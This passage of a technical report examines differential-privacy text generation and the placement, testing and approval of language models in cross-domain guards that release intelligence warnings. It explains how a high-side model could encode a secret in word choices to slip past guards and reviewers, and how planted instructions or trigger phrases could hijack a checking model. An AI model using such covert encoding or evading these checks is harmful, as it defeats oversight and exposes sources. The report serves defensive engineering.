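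With settings that the researchers found to work well, one document can change the probability of any token by only about 4 per cent, but these small effects add up. By their formula, ε is about 1.1 after 100 tokens drawn from the sensitive prompts and about 3.5 after 1,000, not counting the privacy loss from the comparison in the fifth step. With a fine-tuned model, the privacy loss occurs only during training, so generating more text does not increase ε.

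Amin and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic texts this way, while earlier work in private prediction had produced fewer than ten. They then used 64 synthetic news items as examples to show a small model how to sort news by topic. At ε = 1, the model sorted 79 per cent of real items correctly, compared with 85 per cent with real examples and 25 per cent with no examples.

Batches of 250 require a lot of computation, since every token needs 250 predictions. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta observed in *InvisibleInk* (2025) that most of each score reflects ordinary knowledge of language, which needs no protection. Their method first calculates the scores without any sensitive document, then clips only the difference that each document makes. That difference varies about a tenth as much as the scores, which allows much smaller batches.

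They tested the method on hospital discharge notes using MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts resemble real ones (100 is the best score). At ε = 10, the score was 72.0 when each synthetic note was generated from seven real ones. A model given no notes scored 68.6. At ε = 1, which gives stronger privacy, the score with seven notes was 66.9, so using the notes brought no improvement that MAUVE could detect.

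*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) groups similar documents and takes the median score rather than the average. This produces better text with less privacy loss, but the strength of the privacy guarantee depends on the data and is known only after the text is generated. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) applies the privacy protection to numerical summaries of the documents' meanings, then uses a separate model to turn the protected summaries into text.

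### Noisy rewriting of a single document

The Ardell warning has one source text, so there is nothing to average. DP-Prompt, which Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, introduced, asks a model to paraphrase the document. It clips the token scores to a range from b₁ to b₂ and draws each token at a temperature T, where a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. For a paraphrase of n tokens:

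> ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁) / T

This guarantee treats any two documents as neighbours, however different they are. A 50-token warning with a score range of 5 and a temperature of 1.5 has an ε of about 333. Reducing ε to 1 would require a range of 0.015, which would make every token in the vocabulary almost equally likely.

In their main experiments, Utpala and colleagues did not clip the scores, because ChatGPT does not reveal them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store numbers up to some limit. That may be formally true, but the resulting ε could be enormous. Their tests measured only whether an attacker could tell which of ten people had written a review. Paraphrasing cut the attacker's score on film reviews by 54 per cent if the attacker had trained only on original reviews, but by 10 per cent if the attacker had trained on paraphrases. Paraphrasing also kept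 the facts, and one paraphrased restaurant review still included the price of the cocktail and the club soda. At Ardell, such a paraphrase might disguise the officer's writing style but still mention the port authority.

DP-Fusion comes closer to what a tearline writer needs, because it protects only some of the words. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, describe these steps:

1. A person or program tags the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
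2. The model predicts the next token of a paraphrase from a copy of the document with all the tagged words removed.
3. It makes another prediction for each group, from a copy with only that group restored.
4. The software mixes each of these predictions with the one from step 2, giving the restored words as much influence as a set limit allows. It then averages the mixtures and draws a token.

The researchers tested DP-Fusion on European court cases, with ε between 16 and 66 and δ at 0.001. An attacker had to pick the right names, dates or case codes from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The most successful attack on ordinary paraphrases worked 63 per cent of the time, even though the model had instructions to protect privacy. It worked 26 to 29 per cent of the time against DP-Fusion and 28 per cent when the researchers deleted the tagged words before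 paraphrasing.

DP-Fusion therefore offered little more protection than deletion, and it kept little more information. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two kinds of paraphrase, it judged DP-Fusion's more informative in 45 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more sensitive words. Somebody must again judge what is sensitive, because the guarantee covers only tagged words and would not protect "10 June" if nobody had tagged it.

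The table summarizes these results. Perplexity measures how well the system's predictions fit the original document, and 1 is a perfect fit. The DP-Prompt figures come from Thareja and colleagues' tests, at the setting where DP-Prompt produced its most readable text.

| Method | What ε covers | ε | Documents behind each text | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | One training sequence | 2 | The whole training set | 11% on trivia (40% without privacy) |
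| Amin and colleagues | One document | 1 | About 250 | 79% accuracy on news (85% with real examples) |
| InvisibleInk | One document | 10 | 7 | MAUVE 72.0 (68.6 with no documents) |
| DP-Fusion | One group of tagged words | 16–66 | 1 | Perplexity 1.42–1.46 (1.46 after deletion) |
| DP-Prompt | The whole document | Over 100,000 | 1 | Perplexity 4.26 |

### A secret in ten documents

A guarantee for each record hides whether any one record was in the collection. A patient's diagnosis may appear in only one note, but an agency's secret can appear in many reports. Suppose ten reports name the same port official as a source, and a program with ε = 1 for each report writes a public overview of the service's files. Let D₀ be the files with all ten reports, D₁ the files with one of them removed, and so on to D₁₀, which has none. Leaving δ aside, the definition applies at each removal:

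> Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] ≤ e² Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O] ≤ … ≤ e¹⁰ Pr[M(D₁₀) ∈ O]

For the ten reports together, ε is 10, so an output can be up to 22,026 times as likely with them as without them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this official is the source. If only one report named the official, the overview could raise that to at most 2.7 per cent. With ten reports, the limit is 99.6 per cent, though the overview may reveal much less than the limit allows. δ also grows, from one in a million to about 1.3 per cent.

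Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge the same limit in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model of that name. They explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. The technical report found no memorised text in about a million randomly chosen samples. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6 per cent of cases. The non-private Gemma 2 2B, trained with a similar recipe, did so in 10.9 per cent. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which counts repeated sequences separately.

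An agency could set ε at 0.1 for each report, so that ten reports had a total ε of 1, but the text would be worse and an eleventh report would exceed that limit. It could also protect all the reports about one source as a single unit. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) takes a related approach, which makes it hard to discover whether a person used a particular word, however often they used it. To group the reports this way, somebody would have to judge which ones concerned the source, including those that never used the name, and differential privacy had seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

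### A warning that must depend on one report

A tearline, by contrast, is useful only if it depends heavily on a single report. Suppose a program writes "Disruption is likely at Ardell from 10 June" 99 per cent of the time when it has the Secret report. If ε is 1, it must write the same warning at least 36 per cent of the time when no such report exists (0.99 / e ≈ 0.36), so partner governments would soon learn to ignore the warning.

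Vinod and colleagues' formula gives a similar result. If a model generates a 50-token text from one document at ε = 1, the document could change the odds between any two candidates for the next token by only about 5 per cent at each step.

Raising ε to 10 would allow a useful warning, with a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 22,000. But it would also allow the program to name the source just as reliably, because the definition treats the strike and the source alike. No value of ε lets the program reveal the strike reliably while protecting the source. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that when any two inputs count as neighbours, it is often hard to get both satisfactory privacy and useful text.

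### Noise on single words

Some older schemes avoid this problem by protecting each word separately. They represent a word as a list of numbers, add noise and choose the word whose numbers are closest to the result. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) compares seven such algorithms. Their privacy guarantee is usually weaker for pairs of words with very different meanings, so it hides whether the original word was "dock" or "harbour" better than whether it was "dock" or "hospital".

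The results can be garbled and still revealing. In Utpala and colleagues' example, a word-level program turned a "tuna appetizer" into a "tuna dessert" and changed an $8 cocktail to $9, but anyone could still recognise the restaurant review. Because word-level methods add noise to each word separately, the surrounding words can also help a reader undo a change. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines how language models exploit this weakness and recommends safer ways to use these methods.

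Researchers have tried to fix these methods. *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) adds noise to common phrases instead of single words, but acknowledges that resisting test attacks is not the same as true privacy. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) compared noisy rewriting with a language-model method that adds no noise. The noisy methods generally defeated attackers better, but the noiseless method produced more readable and coherent text. Noisy rewriting had particular trouble with long documents.

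### Guarantees that did not hold

A mistake in the mathematics can remove the protection without visibly changing the text. In 2021, researchers at Amazon Alexa published ADePT, a system for rewriting what users say to a voice assistant. It turns a sentence into a list of n numbers, limits the list's straight-line distance from zero to C, adds noise to each number and turns the result back into a sentence. The amount of noise needed depends on how far apart two lists can be. ADePT used the straight-line distance between them, which is at most 2C, but its type of noise requires the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, which can reach 2C√n, so it added too little noise.

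Habernal proved the error with two lists, (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3), whose differences add up to 8C/3, more than 2C. For lists of 32 to 1,024 numbers, typical sizes for such systems, the noise would be about 6 to 32 times too small. A system with a claimed ε of 1 would therefore guarantee only an ε of about 6 to 32. In a simulation with 32 numbers, almost no pair of sentences had the claimed protection.

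Habernal contacted ADePT's designers several times to check the formula but got no answer. He proposed two corrections, changing how the system limits the lists or adding more noise, and expected either to make the rewritten sentences less useful. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023), which introduces a later system, accepts his finding. *DP-Rewrite* (2022), by Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal, had already reported another privacy leak in the way ADePT's designers first trained it.

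Reviewers had accepted ADePT for a scientific conference, so publication is not enough evidence that a guarantee holds. NIST, the US standards institute, has since issued advice for buyers and developers. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes common "privacy hazards" that arise when people put the mathematics into practice.

### Trends and synthetic records

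Differential privacy suits releases that should not depend on any one record. The Corvanian service could use it to publish an overview of the causes of port delays, based on thousands of reports from unrelated sources. A hospital could use it to release synthetic notes for research, but it should protect all of a patient's notes together. If each patient has 15 notes, as in the nursing records that Neamatullah and colleagues studied, an ε of 1 per note allows an ε of up to 15 per patient.

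Synthetic reports could also help with the shortage of marked government records for testing detectors. An agency could generate reports that resemble its own and give them to outside researchers. It would still have to check them for any code name or method that recurs throughout its files, since the model is likely to reproduce recurring details. For a tearline from one report, the agency would do better to have a person approve each fact.

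## Placing the final check between networks

After a person approves the facts for the Ardell warning, the text must then move from the Corvanian service's Secret network to one that partner governments can read. Engineers call the more restricted network the high side and the other the low side. A guard between them checks everything that passes. It is the last place to stop a release error, so how much harm a language model's mistake can do depends largely on where the model is placed relative to the guard.

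### From operators to filters

Early guards relied on people. ACCAT GUARD, named after an American military test bed, linked two databases at different security levels. Landwehr explains in a December 1981 survey of secure systems that its operators monitored requests from the low database and sanitised the answers before they went back down. Perrine (2002) recounts in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)* that the guard later ran on KSOS, a security kernel (a small operating-system core that enforces the access rules). The kernel offered programs only 32 operations, but its designers still had to split the specification into five pieces to check it with a theorem prover.

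Other guards needed fewer people. In FORSCOM GUARD, which the US Army was testing in 1981, one operator screened the traffic for several terminals. The software helped by tracking what each user was probably doing. Designers of two other guards, for NASA's shuttle planners and a Korean air intelligence system, wanted no operator. Their software would distinguish an editing command, which gets a standard response, from a database query that might return something significant.

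Requiring a person's approval did not guarantee a careful decision. SIGMA, a military message system of the same period, prompted users to confirm any action that could cause an insecure flow of information. According to Landwehr, most users confirmed everything without thinking about the implications.

### One file on its way down

Suppose an analyst submits the Ardell warning as a word-processing file. The steps below combine controls from NIST's catalogue for American federal systems, Special Publication 800-53, with Australian guidance, mainly the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). Real guards vary in the order and detail of these steps.

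1. A reviewer authorises the release and signs the file digitally, so that the guard can detect any later change. Australia requires this for exports from Secret and Top Secret systems, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026).
2. The guard, which blocks everything by default, accepts the file and checks the signature.
3. It checks that the contents match the specification of a permitted file type. The file's name is not enough.
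4. It takes the file apart and builds a new one in a simpler format, such as plain text. This removes metadata, hidden text and earlier versions, all of which can survive in a redacted PDF.
5. It compares the file's label with the levels that the low side may hold.
6. It searches for forbidden words, such as "Corvanian".
7. If the rules cannot settle the case, a person reviews the file, with software to reveal any hidden content.
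8. The guard quarantines a file that fails any check and gives the low side no explanation.
9. A file that passes goes through a data diode, which is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.
10. A log records who authorised the transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. Australian staff must check all such logs for Secret and Top Secret systems at least monthly.

NIST rates the conversion in step 4 among the most effective ways to stop hidden data from leaving. The conversion works even if no one has found the hidden data.

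### Rules for the pipeline

AC-4(28), one of two NIST controls on how the filters fit together, calls for "a linear content filter pipeline that is enforced with discretionary and mandatory access controls". Discretionary controls are permissions that a file's owner can change, while mandatory ones, like Bell and LaPadula's rules, apply to everyone. In a linear pipeline, the access controls can allow each filter to read only what the previous one has passed, so a file must go through every filter to reach the low side. If the filters work in parallel, a file may take a route that skips one of them.

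AC-4(27) calls for "redundant and independent filtering mechanisms for each data type", so that one faulty filter cannot let a file through. Independent filters must use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. NIST gives the example of two JPEG filters that use different vendors' libraries. If each filter misses 1 bad file in 100, both miss only 1 in 10,000 when the misses are independent, but 1 in 100 when the misses come from a fault in a shared library.

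British guidance also favours several checks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. The introduction to the NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate risk. The NCSC wrote the guidance for organisations whose attackers can exploit unknown flaws and chain several attacks.

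### Forms and prose

Guards work best with fixed-format messages. If the Ardell warning were a short form with fields for the port, start date, duration and label, the guard could check every field completely and reject anything else. The guard could not verify that the date was correct, but the form would have no room for a phrase like "port staff familiar with union plans".

A guard can check much less in free prose. NIST classes ordinary writing as unstructured data because its structure does not help in writing rules for classifying its content. Word lists miss paraphrases. The Australian Signals Directorate warns more generally that as data gets more complex, confidence in the checks falls and the risk of a leak rises.

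The service could therefore send only the form and have a program on the low side turn it into sentences. That program could even be a language model, since it would receive only the permitted facts.

### Secrets in innocent wording

Some engineers believe no automated method can securely downgrade material from a system-high network, because hostile software there could have changed any feature the guard relies on or hidden a secret in harmless-looking content.

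At Ardell, a hidden secret would need very little room. Suppose the software chooses one word from each pair:

> Disruption is [likely / probable] at the Ardell container terminal [from / starting] 10 June, for [about / roughly] four days.

The three choices carry one bit each, so the sentence has eight versions, enough to identify any of the six suspects. All eight comply with the release rule, and nobody without the code could find the name in them. At three bits per warning, 43 warnings could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

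The engineers are right if "securely" means that nothing can leak. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data, and that a guard for complex file types can only reduce how much gets out. It adds that a list of forbidden words will not by itself stop a deliberate leak.

But the objection also applies to human review. An officer who approved the sentence above would have no reason to prefer "likely" to "probable". The Australian Signals Directorate considers people unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, especially when the data is long or arrives often. The objection is therefore no reason to trust a person over a filter when the high side is hostile. A person is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a warning that mentions the port authority.

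A guard can also limit the leak. If the high side sends only the form and a fixed template supplies the sentence, the three word choices disappear. The fields and the timing of each warning could still carry a code, but the guard can deal with the timing by releasing warnings at set hours. Automation is reasonable for a service that can accept a small and roughly known leak, but a service that can accept none has to keep the networks apart.

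A language model on the high side makes free prose riskier because the model chooses among far more than eight wordings. Holtzman and West found that a secret can affect those choices even without an attacker. A second model inside the guard could paraphrase the text, which would disrupt most codes based on word choice. But this second model would be writing new text after the last human review, and could drop the word "probably" from the forecast.

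### Author, extra filter or approver

Let R mean that the text passes the conventional filters, h that the human reviewer approves it, and m that the language model does. The model's role then determines what has to be true before a text leaves:

| Role of the model | Condition for release | What a missed secret leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the draft | R and h | A release error, if the filters and the reviewer miss it too |
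| Extra filter that can only block | R and h and m | The same result as without the model |
| Approver in place of the reviewer | R and m | A release error, if the filters miss it too |

An author is nominally outside the trusted computing base, because a reviewer must approve its draft before release. This holds only if the reviewer can recognise what is wrong with the draft, which is fairly easy when the draft is a form. If the draft is fluent prose and the reviewer is like SIGMA's users, a paraphrased secret would probably get through, and the author would in practice be part of the trusted computing base.

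**An extra filter** is the safest of the three. Any text that satisfies "R and h and m" also satisfies "R and h", so the model cannot release anything that the service would otherwise have withheld. To preserve this, the guard should give the model a copy of the text and accept only a verdict in return. Otherwise a hijacked model could alter the text that gets released. The code that enforces this becomes part of the trusted computing base, but the model does not.

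The extra filter still has drawbacks. The reviewer may read less carefully because the model has already checked the text, which would weaken h. Someone could plant an instruction in the union leaflet that makes the model block a genuine warning. A pattern of blocked warnings can also reveal information to a partner who expected them.

Agent libOS, Zhang's system for controlling language-model agents, applies a strict version of this rule. Its classifier examines the meaning of requests and returns findings from a fixed list, along with its confidence. The format has no general field for "allow" or "deny". A finding can veto an automatic approval or send the request to a person, but it cannot supply a missing permission, change a label or permanently refuse a request. Zhang leaves the classifier off by default and provides a "shadow" mode, which records what it would have done without affecting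 any decision. A guard could similarly send suspicious warnings to an officer, so that the model's false alarms would delay warnings without permanently blocking them.

**An approver** belongs in the trusted computing base, along with its weights, its instructions, the software that runs it and anyone who can change them. FLOWSEAL's checking model has this role. The designers of KSOS thought an operating-system core of 10,000 lines was much too big to verify, and a language model has billions of weights. The service would have to rely on testing and formal product evaluation instead of verification.

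Australia's rules do not require a human to approve an export. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the "trustworthy source" that signs it may be a person or a service, provided the chief information security officer has verified and authorised that source. A language model would need the same authorisation and might not get it. An approving model would be most useful for releasing free prose, because conventional filters can usually handle forms without one. But those filters are also least likely to catch the model's mistakes in free prose.

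A model that handles secrets would have to run on equipment approved for them, wherever it is placed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) explains that a gateway takes on the highest classification of the networks it connects. A model inside the guard at Ardell would therefore be part of a Secret system.

### Whether two models make two filters

A service might try to satisfy AC-4(27) by using language models from two companies. The models could meet NIST's definition of independence if they run on different software in separate processes. But that definition concerns code and libraries, and a model's judgement depends mostly on its training. Two models trained on much of the same text may miss the same paraphrase even if they share no code.

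The benefit of a second model depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Let q be the share of leaks that each model misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means none and 1 means that they always miss the same leaks. The chance that both miss a leak is:

> q² + ρq(1 − q)

| Correlation | Leaks that both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
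| 0.6 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses nearly seven times as common as they would be for independent filters.

Some of the tests described earlier suggest that models share weaknesses. Otroshi Shahreza's indirect requests worked on models from five developers, but not on a sixth developer's. That test does not show whether the models failed on the same records.

Wen and Li's results allow a rough check of that. After masking, their 12 attackers identified an interview's subject 62 per cent of the time on average. If their failures had been independent, all 12 would have failed on about 1 interview in 110,000. In fact they all failed on 15 per cent. This may be partly because masking left no usable clue in some interviews, in which case failing was not a mistake. Still, the gap is far too large to justify multiplying the models' error rates together. The service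 should instead plant secrets in its own documents and count how many both models miss.

How the guard combines the two verdicts also matters. The critic and judge in Larooij and Graus's test wrongly cleared 476 sentences. If the second opinion could only have added flags, those sentences would have stayed flagged, but so would the 611 that the pair cleared correctly, and a person would have had to read them.

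Models that lack the same fact, such as how many people knew about 10 June, will make the same mistake, however differently their developers built them. Adding a reviewer who has read the source's file protects against that mistake better than adding another model.

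## Testing and approving a model for the release role

If a language model can approve a warning without a human, it belongs to the trusted computing base, and the Corvanian service needs strong evidence that the model won't release a secret. Governments have published criteria for such evidence since the 1980s. A neural network cannot meet some of the strictest criteria, so the service would have to rely mainly on tests.

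### What high assurance requires

To reach A1, the Orange Book's highest class, a developer must write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of what the trusted computing base does, then map that specification to the source code. The developer must also search for covert channels, hidden ways of passing information in violation of the policy, such as varying how long a program takes to respond. The design must be simple, and a team of testers must try to break it.

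The Common Criteria (2022), the international successor to the Orange Book, set similar requirements. A product at the sixth of their seven grades needs a formal model of selected policies and "minimally complex internals", and must resist highly capable attackers. The seventh grade adds a formal specification, and evaluators must confirm all of the developer's test results. In practice, this grade suits only products with a narrow security function that people can analyse formally.

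| Requirement | Can a language model meet it? | Closest available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formal policy model | Only for the system around it | A proof that nothing leaves without approval |
| Specification matched to code | No | Tests on reports with agreed answers |
| Covert-channel analysis | A substitute | A limit in bits, if the output is a form or a fixed list |
| Small, simple design | No | Simple conventional code that restricts the model |
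| Penetration testing | Yes | The same kind of test, with less certain repairs |

The assessment in the second row is harsh because nobody can match a neural network's weights to a specification line by line. Evaluators could check the program that runs the network, which is fairly ordinary code that mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But the same program can run a careful model or a reckless one, depending on the weights.

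The old limits on covert channels are too high for this job. Under the Orange Book's guideline, channels slower than 1 bit per second are acceptable in most applications. One port form a day can carry about 14.5 bits, a rate nearly 6,000 times lower, yet a single form is more than enough to identify one of the six suspects at Ardell.

Penetration testing carries over best to language models. An A1 team has at least three people, who spend at least three months on the work and design at least 25 attacks of their own. The developer must correct any flaws and show that the corrections have not introduced new ones. Showing this is harder with a language model, because retraining it to stop one leak can change how it handles unrelated reports.

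The Orange Book assigned systems to its lower classes if evaluators could judge them only by testing, because no test of something so complex can be exhaustive and a later attack might always succeed. A language model would fall into the same group.

### Three separate objections

Critics who call a language model unpredictable may mean that its output varies between runs, that nobody has specified its correct behaviour, or that nobody can review its internals. These problems can occur separately:

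- A program that picks ten files at random for an audit gives varying output, but its specification is exact and anyone can read its code.
- A list of forbidden words is readable and always gives the same answer. But nobody can specify formally which texts "convey only permitted facts", so nobody can prove that the list is complete.
- Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a slower algorithm, which presumably gives testers a correct answer to compare with. But nobody can read a rule in its weights.

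A language model that writes releases has all three problems. Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, solves only the first. The service would also have to keep the hardware and software the same, because small rounding differences can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Investigators could then reproduce any error, but a model that mishandles one report in 1,000 would still mishandle reports at that rate.

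Without a specification, it is harder to decide what counts as a failure. Engineers usually derive tests from stated requirements, but a trained model's intended behaviour is implicit in its training examples. At Ardell, reviewers would have to judge each warning against the release rule, and they might disagree.

A common check on how thorough tests are, used for aircraft software, is to measure how much of the program they have exercised. This check does not work for a language model, whose weights are unreadable. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one test can give 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree.

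### What a clean test shows

Tests can still limit how often the model is likely to fail. Suppose the service runs n independent tests, and the model has probability p of making a release error in each. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The service therefore needs about 30,000 tests without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. With one error, it needs about 47,000 tests in total, and with two, about 63,000.

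The State Department's cable trial used a random sample, so the same method applies. The ten or so disagreements in 2,037 releases give an upper bound of about 0.8 per cent on the error rate. At that rate, there would be about 800 errors across all the cables on which the department accepted the program's decision, compared with nearly 500 at the observed rate. Stehle and colleagues make a looser claim, putting accuracy at 99 per cent, plus or minus one point. Even with no errors in 2,037 cables, the upper bound would have been about 1 in 680.

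Reviewers checked an unstated share of the 13,089 pages in HHS's pilot, and HHS reported no missed names, addresses or identifying numbers in them. If they checked 500 pages at random, the upper bound on the share of pages with a miss is 0.6 per cent, or about 79 of the pilot's pages. If they checked 50 at random, the bound is roughly ten times higher. If they chose the pages for convenience, no bound applies. A bound for the 13,089 pages also would not cover the department's other tests, one of which involved a spreadsheet with 231,457 cells.

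The tests must also be independent. A hundred versions of one report with different names provide much less evidence than a hundred separate reports, because a model that misreads one version will probably misread the others.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some software has to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Repairing faults as they are found would not save enough time. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach such a target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

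They also show that testing becomes feasible if a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run them quickly. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, while the Corvanian service might send one or two port warnings a day. The service could run 30,000 tests without much trouble, but somebody would have to judge the answers. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a working year.

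Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that a second run of the same length will also be clean is therefore only 50 per cent. If we count documents instead of hours, 30,000 clean tests give a 50 per cent chance that the next 30,000 releases will all be clean, and a 97 per cent chance that the next 1,000 will be.

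A good record with similar products adds less confidence than one might expect. If a developer's five previous models all met the target, another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives an expected chance of (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86 per cent, that the sixth will too. They add that such evidence counts only if the new product closely resembles the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

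### Inputs that an attacker chooses

These calculations assume that the tests resemble the reports the model will process in use, but an attacker can choose an unusual input. Suppose one ordinary report in a million contains a phrase that makes the model name the source every time. A random sample of 30,000 test reports has a 97 per cent chance of not including the phrase. The service could then correctly conclude that the error rate on ordinary reports is below 1 in 10,000, while an attacker who knew the phrase could succeed at every attempt.

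Adding known attacks to the test set shows only how well the model resists those attacks. Shim and colleagues tested written instructions that resisted earlier attacks well but failed against three new ones, and repeating the old attacks 30,000 times would not have revealed the weakness. A report on attack testing should therefore state who attacked the model, for how long and with what access, because a success rate alone does not show how hard anybody searched for weaknesses.

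### Standards for machine learning

Aviation authorities have done some of the most detailed work on approving neural networks. They grade software from level A, where a failure could destroy an aircraft, down to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially exclude machine learning from levels A and B. It will accept only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on a way for Collins to certify its altitude adviser at level D, a low level, because the pilot is free to ignore the advice.

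Both agencies want the model to stop learning before it enters service. EASA also expects the hardware and software that run it to stay the same. If either changes, the applicant must work out which evidence to gather again.

Rules for language models are further behind. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later. In June, EASA (2026) proposed further guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate without a person present. The international standard ED-324 will at first cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing the standard, still lists it as under development.

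Ardell would benefit from a principle in EASA's September paper for aviation authorities. EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. A model that drafts a four-field form for an officer to check therefore needs less evidence than one that approves free prose. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

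Engineers who design safety systems such as emergency shutdowns have general guidance on AI in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation, and comments on a draft of its worked examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. BSI, the British standards body, says TS 22440 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. The second resembles a guard that checks a model's output. The main existing standard, IEC 61508, strongly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. But it also recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

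In May, ISO/IEC published a new edition of *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026), the international standard behind the Common Criteria's assurance requirements. On 1 October, speakers at the ICC Conference (2026) proposed a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements, for machine-learning systems in general. The Corvanian service would still have to decide what counts as a release error and how many it could accept.

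### An approval file for the port warnings

Suppose the service wants a model to read Secret reports about ports and fill in a form for partner governments. An officer approves each form, and a fixed template turns it into a warning. The service sends about 500 warnings a year. Its approval file might look like this:

| Entry | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Secret reports on port disruption, without attachments. The form has four fields: port, start date, duration and credibility. The officer refers any date that few people knew to the report's originator. |
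| Configuration | One fixed version of the model, its instructions, software, hardware and random seed. |
| Error budget | At most 1 release error in 10,000 warnings. The model may make 1 in 1,000, and the officer may miss 1 in 10 of those. The model may withhold at most 5 per cent of releasable facts. |
| Test set | 3,000 past reports, chosen at random and absent from the model's training data. Two reviewers agree on the correct form for each before the model sees it. One release error means failure. |
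| Attack testing | Three specialists with full access to the model spend three months on it and devise at least 25 new attacks. Any attack that gets a protected fact into a form blocks approval. |
| Human check | The officer compares every form with the report. Before approval, the officer must catch all 30 errors that testers have planted among correct forms. Planting continues in service. |
| Re-approval | Required every year and after any change to the configuration, with new test reports and new attacks. |
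| Shut-off | One confirmed release error, one planted error that the officer misses, or a new type of report that the test set did not cover. Officers then write the warnings by hand. |

The service divides the error budget because it probably does not have 30,000 port reports. It needs 3,000 clean reports to show that the model's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. An officer who misses more than 1 error in 10 has less than a 5 per cent chance of catching all 30 planted ones. Multiplying the two limits gives a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own. Testers should therefore plant errors that earlier versions of the model made. Each officer would have to pass the test separately.

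The limit on withholding keeps a model from passing by leaving every form blank. The service can use the same 3,000 reports to check whether a model stays within that limit.

The test will also reject some good models. A model that makes 1 error in 10,000 reports is ten times better than the budget requires, but it has about a 26 per cent chance of failing. A model that makes 1 error in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A developer who submitted 14 such versions would have an even chance of getting one through. The service should therefore limit the number of attempts and use new reports each time. If it reused the same reports, the developer could correct the known mistakes without making the model more reliable on other reports.

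An improved model needs the full test again because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing it fail. If the model's supplier releases an update every month, the service should keep the approved version until the next one has passed the test.

One release error can be enough evidence to justify shutting the system down. At the budgeted rate, 500 warnings a year should produce about one error every 20 years. An error in the first year would therefore suggest that the model or the officer is less reliable than the tests indicated, or that somebody has found an attack the specialists missed.
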